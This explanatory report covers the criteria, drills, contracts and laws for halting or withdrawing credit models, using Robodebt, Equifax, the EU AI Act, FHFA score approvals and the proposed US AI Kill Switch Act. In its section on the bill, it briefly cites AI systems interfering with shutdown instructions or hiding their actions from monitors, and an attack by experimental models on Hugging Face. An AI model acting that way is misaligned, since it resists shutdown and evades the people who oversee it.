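Criteria for stopping a model have to refer to events that people can't easily put off or redefine. The rule "Stop if the lawyers find the model unlawful" would not have halted Robodebt in August 2018, because the legal advice was only a draft and officials never asked for a final version. A better rule would have been "Restrict the model when any lawyer, court or validator says in writing that it may be unlawful, until someone outside the business answers in writing." The example lender could write a similar rule for version 3.2, and numerical rules for refusals and failed test applications.

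If staff treat the list of stopping criteria as complete, a manager who sees something strange that isn't on it may conclude that they have no right to stop the model. The criteria should therefore say when managers must stop the model, and also let them stop it on suspicion in other cases. Sultan Meghji, a consultant and former official of a US banking regulator, told American Banker that most institutions using AI have not defined what abnormal behaviour looks like. He gave no figures, but his claim is consistent with the surveys.

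#### Independence from sales targets

If the people who can stop a model are no longer paid on commission, they move out of the first row of the table. This is the largest single gain available, and it costs little. The FSB goes further in its draft and would assign monitoring after deployment to staff who did not help design the system, since designers may be slow to doubt their own work.

Pay is only part of the problem. The officials who ran Robodebt earned no commission on debts, and the bankers in the European experiment said they put their company's interests first. A risk manager on a fixed salary may still report to an executive who has promised the board a certain volume of loans. The lender can reduce this pressure by having someone outside lending set the manager's pay and review each stop. But someone outside lending also knows less about the business, and may mistake the effects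 of a successful advertisement for a fault in the model.

#### Timed drills

Drills can measure how quickly a model can be stopped, so that nobody has to guess. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in live use "isn't a control". But an ordinary drill tests only the login, the telephone numbers and the software, not people's willingness to stop a model, because everyone knows that the stop is harmless and expected.

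The lender could test whether the duty manager is willing to stop the model by occasionally showing them a false sign of trouble, such as a doubled refusal rate, without saying that it is a test. If the manager stops the model, the fallback takes over for a few minutes and the lender records how long the decision took. If the manager hasn't stopped it after half an hour, a colleague ends the test and asks why. Managers should know that such tests happen, and the results should not affect their pay, or they will learn to stop the model whenever somebody might be watching.

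Even a clean record on such tests proves little. If managers pass twelve in a row, the lender can be 95% confident only that they would fail to act less than about 22% of the time. Testing too often would do harm, because staff would start to mistake real alarms for planted ones. One test a month is probably near the limit, so a lender would need several years of tests, or pooled results from other lenders, to learn how often its managers act.

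## Who outside the lender can withdraw a model?

The tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt in 2017 could decide only the case in front of him, so the Australian government could keep using the same method on other people. With such cases in mind, some people argue that someone outside an organisation must be able to withdraw its model if the organisation gains from the model's errors or won't admit them.

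Opponents could still object that outsiders know less about the consequences of withdrawing a model. A regulator about to ban a score may not know that a lender's loan prices depend on it, or that the lender has never tested its fallback. A regulator or vendor can also stop the same model at hundreds of firms, whereas a duty manager stops it at only one lender.

### When a vendor withdraws its own model

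A model's vendor is the outsider most likely to withdraw it from a lender. The vendor may recall a score because it has found a fault, or retire a version it no longer wants to maintain.

To recall a credit score, the vendor has to switch it off, identify the wrong scores and supply the right ones, since lenders have already acted on the wrong results. Equifax first told lenders about its 2022 error about six weeks after repairing it, too late for them to stop using the wrong scores. Suppose a vendor begins to suspect a fault on the tenth day of the 21 days it lasts, and its contract requires a warning within a day, even before it knows the cause. The example lender could then switch to its fallback at the end of day 11 and avoid making 120,000 decisions with the faulty score.

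The notice a provider gives before retiring a model may be too short. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Suppose the example lender used a hosted language model to read every payslip, and needed four weeks to adapt its software to a replacement, six weeks to validate the replacement and four weeks to run both models side by side. The switch would take 98 days. With only the minimum notice, the lender would lose the old model 38 days before the switch was complete, and 456,000 applications would arrive in that time.

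In its June draft, the Reserve Bank of India asked firms to secure several things in their contracts with model suppliers: enough technical documentation to validate the model, a right of audit for the firm and its supervisor, and arrangements for continuity and exit. It set no notice periods. The example lender might ask for these terms:

| Event | What the contract should give the lender |
|---|---|
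| The vendor suspects a fault | A warning within 24 hours, with the dates and features that may be wrong |
| The vendor confirms a fault | Corrected scores for every affected applicant |
| The vendor retires a version | Access to the old version for at least 100 days after the new one is available |
| The lender suspects a fault | The right to stop using the score at once, without paying for unused volume |
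| The vendor halts the service | An error message that software can't mistake for a score |
| The vendor goes out of business | A copy of the model from an independent custodian, or time to move elsewhere |

The payment term is easy to overlook, but a lender that must pay for 360,000 scores a month, whether or not it uses them, has a reason to keep using a suspect score. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to negotiate any of these terms on its own, which is an argument for supervisors to expect the same terms from every firm.

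### Correction, withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

Under Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations that use it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

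The Act defines *withdrawing* a system as keeping it from reaching new customers, and *recalling* it as getting it back from existing users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A vendor that withdraws a faulty credit score stops selling it, but lenders that already have the score could go on using it.

*Market surveillance authorities*, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can act against a provider's wishes. For AI that regulated financial firms use in their financial services, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, which weakens the objection that outsiders don't know the business. An authority that finds a breach gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. If neither another member state nor the European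 Commission objects within three months, the other countries have to take suitable measures too. An authority can also step in when a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

In fifteen working days, or three weeks, version 3.2 would decide 252,000 applications. Except in urgent cases, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure. This process is far too slow for an emergency, but it lets a lender explain what depends on the model and what would replace it.

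The duties apply to credit models from 2 December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk rules, so nobody has yet tested them on a credit model. A model already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives a lender with an old scorecard a reason to avoid significant design changes.

### Approved credit scores for American mortgages

In the American mortgage market, an outside body already approves credit scores by name and version. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and package them into securities. To sell a loan to either company, a lender generally has to supply a score from an approved model. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which now calls itself US Federal Housing, regulates both companies.

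eCFR's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019) sets out the procedure. The two companies invite applications when the FHFA tells them to. They test each score for accuracy, including at two or more points in the economic cycle, and then assess its effects on fair lending, competition and their own operations. The tests may take 180 days, the wider assessment 240, and the FHFA's review of the result 45, which comes to about 15 months before any extensions. After the first round of applications, a new score has to be more accurate than any that the companies already require.

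The rule has no shorter process for a revised score and doesn't define how large a revision must be for the score to count as a new model. It also has no test for changes at the credit bureaus that compute the scores, such as the change that caused Equifax's error.

The rule covers withdrawal in less detail than approval. The companies may replace a score once they have approved a new one, and a score's developer has no right to continued use. But an approval has no end date, and the rule contains no emergency procedure. The agency can still act very fast. The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender* describes how the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, opened one of the new scores to every approved lender on 3 September 2026 with a post that began "EFFECTIVE IMMEDIATELY". He could presumably remove a score just as abruptly.

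Three scores now have approval. The table also covers loans that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a separate government agency, insures against default:

| Score | Loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | FHA loans, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO | Usable, with no retirement date | Usable |
| VantageScore 4.0 | Usable by every approved lender since September 2026 | Usable |
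| FICO 10T | Approved in 2022 but not yet usable | Usable |

The FHFA aims to pilot FICO 10T in December 2027, begin a limited release in April 2028 and reach broad use that September, but it warns that these dates may change (Once, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, 2026). Under the FHA's rules, a lender may submit several scores for a borrower, but the lowest one counts (The Legal 500, *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0*, 2026).

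Classic FICO shows how hard it is to retire a score that a whole market uses. In October 2023, the FHFA and the two companies planned to retire it in the last quarter of 2025, according to Inman's *Rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back* (2025). In January 2025, they dropped that date after lenders and others asked for more time. According to its October 2026 status page, FHFA still expects to retire the score and will give advance notice. A slow exit is suitable for a score that is merely old, and nothing here suggests that Classic FICO is dangerous. But if the agency had found a serious fault in it before VantageScore arrived, lenders would have had no approved alternative.

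They now have a second score to switch to, though the switch would not be smooth. Desmond Smith, an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage, told Once's magazine about borrowers with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708, which is high enough to put them in a cheaper price band. Others score lower on the new model. If the FHFA withdrew one score overnight, some borrowers would be offered a different price even though their finances had not changed.

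### Trading algorithms with identifiers

Under a February 2025 circular from India's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, an outside party can stop an individual algorithm. The circular covers small investors who trade by algorithm through a broker. After several postponements, it has applied to all brokers since April 2026.

The broker has to get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers, and again for any change to an approved algorithm. The exchange gives each algorithm an identifier, which is attached to every order the algorithm places. If a provider keeps an algorithm's logic secret from its users, it must also register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again when the logic changes. The exchange must be able to use a kill switch on orders with a single identifier.

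An exchange can reject an algorithm's orders without any access to the broker's computers, because every order passes through the exchange. The broker's other algorithms can keep trading. But the algorithm's identifier is only a label, so a provider can quietly edit the code and keep the old number. A digest of the code would make such an edit harder to hide.

The exchange also can't tell how a stop will affect the investor. Suppose an algorithm buys shares and then limits the risk by selling futures, a position that gains value if the shares fall. If the exchange blocks the algorithm's identifier between the two steps, the investor owns the shares without the protection.

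Consumer loans don't pass through a single point like this. Fannie Mae's underwriting software comes close for mortgages, since it could reject applications that rely on a withdrawn score. For the example lender's personal loans, the nearest equivalent is the credit bureau, which can stop supplying a score but can't shut down version 3.2.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy models, not just stop using them. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022, it reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data.

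The FTC's December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to credit, because the system made judgements about individuals. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed customers, searched them or accused them of theft. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using such systems for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any models built from them, and to tell others who had received them to do the same.

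By then, Rite Aid had not used the system for more than three years, so the order could only prevent future harm. It now has little practical effect, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025. A later commission can also undo these settlements. In July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI, and in December the FTC set aside one against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, although that order had not required anyone to delete a model. The FTC generally has no authority over banks, but it covers many other lenders.

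A regulator should have the lender stop using a credit model but not delete it right away, because the lender needs that version and its data to find the people it wrongly refused. The lender should keep a locked copy until it has compensated them, and then delete it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill now before the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to stop its AI system or cut off users after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars of economic damage through conduct that nobody intended. The department would also require certain AI companies to maintain the means to stop their systems or cut off users. Companies would have to preserve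 a model when they shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

The measures would have to be proportionate, and the bill lists milder ones than a shutdown, such as slowing the system or moving its users to an earlier version. The company would carry out the order, so the government wouldn't get a switch of its own, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to 20 million dollars a day. A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could then go to court.

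The bill would not cover version 3.2. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The example lender could fit its formula on a laptop, and doesn't sell it. Even a widely sold credit score would take far less computing than the threshold, so the bill would not cover an error as costly as Equifax's. The department would have to update the definitions every year, so the limits could change, but the factors it must weigh have more to do with national security than lending.

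The example lender would still lose its payslip reader if the department suspended the large language model it runs on. The AI company would have to notify users of the order "to the extent practicable", but would not have to do so in advance, and only the company could appeal. The lender's applicants would have no say. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same worry about firms that depend on such a model.

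In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government is unlikely to stop an intrusion quickly with such a law and more likely to misuse it. He also fears that companies would meet the official standard and then stop improving. The bill's text gives some support to his doubt about speed, since the department would have to consult two other officials and determine that an incident had already occurred. His prediction of misuse is harder to assess without any orders to examine. The article also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the attack by experimental OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But Lieu's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before the date that Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control* gives for OpenAI's disclosure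 of its role.

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) listed the bill as under deliberation. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### When many lenders lose the same model

A shared model is more dangerous to stop than a private one because applicants have fewer places to go. Imagine 20 lenders the size of the example lender, all using the same vendor's score, and suppose that anyone who can't get an answer applies to another of the 20:

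| Lenders that stop | Extra applications at each of the others | What applicants face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Hardly any delay |
| 10 | 100% | Slow answers everywhere |
| 20 | None left to take them | A queue that grows by 220,000 a day |

The last figure assumes that each lender has as many underwriters as the example lender.

When lenders share a model, stopping it does more harm, but so does leaving a faulty one on, so sharing doesn't by itself favour waiting. Suppose a delayed answer costs 20 euros instead of 5 when no other lender can help. Stopping the model then costs 10,000 euros an hour at each lender, while a fault that doubles refusals still costs 15,000. Stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault exceeds two in three, up from one in six. But a fault in a shared score also affects applicants at every lender that uses it, so each wrong refusal does more harm. If the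 cost of a wrong refusal also quadruples, from 100 euros to 400, the threshold falls back to one in six.

An outsider with data from all 20 lenders could also notice faults that no single lender can see. Suppose a fault like Equifax's causes two extra refusals an hour, or 48 a day, at each lender. Chance alone moves one lender's daily refusals by about 50, so the lender could not tell the fault from ordinary variation. Across all 20, the fault adds 960 refusals a day, while chance moves the total by only about 220. The outsider would have as much evidence after one day as a single lender would have after 20. The outsider would still have to rule out causes such as a payday or bad economic news, which would shift every lender's figures together.

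The vendor is in the best position to withdraw a model, but has the most to lose from announcing a fault. A supervisor would lose less by doing so, but would need daily figures that lenders don't normally send it.

Approving a second model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. Fannie Mae reported that 37% of conventional applications in its underwriting software carried a VantageScore in September 2026, the month every lender gained access. That makes the mortgage market less dependent on FICO. But the three big credit bureaus own VantageScore, and both scores use those bureaus' records, so a fault in the records could make both unreliable.

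Lenders can also share a fallback. If all 20 lenders plan to switch to the same rival score, a vendor that normally serves four lenders of this size would suddenly have 24. In its draft, the Reserve Bank of India asked firms to consider their dependence on a small number of AI providers, but a firm can't see its competitors' emergency plans. A supervisor could collect the plans, count how many lenders name the same replacement, and ask some of them to choose another. When the supervisor has to withdraw a shared model that isn't causing severe harm, it could begin with the largest loans, or with the lenders whose fallbacks have passed a recent drill, and give the others a few days to prepare.
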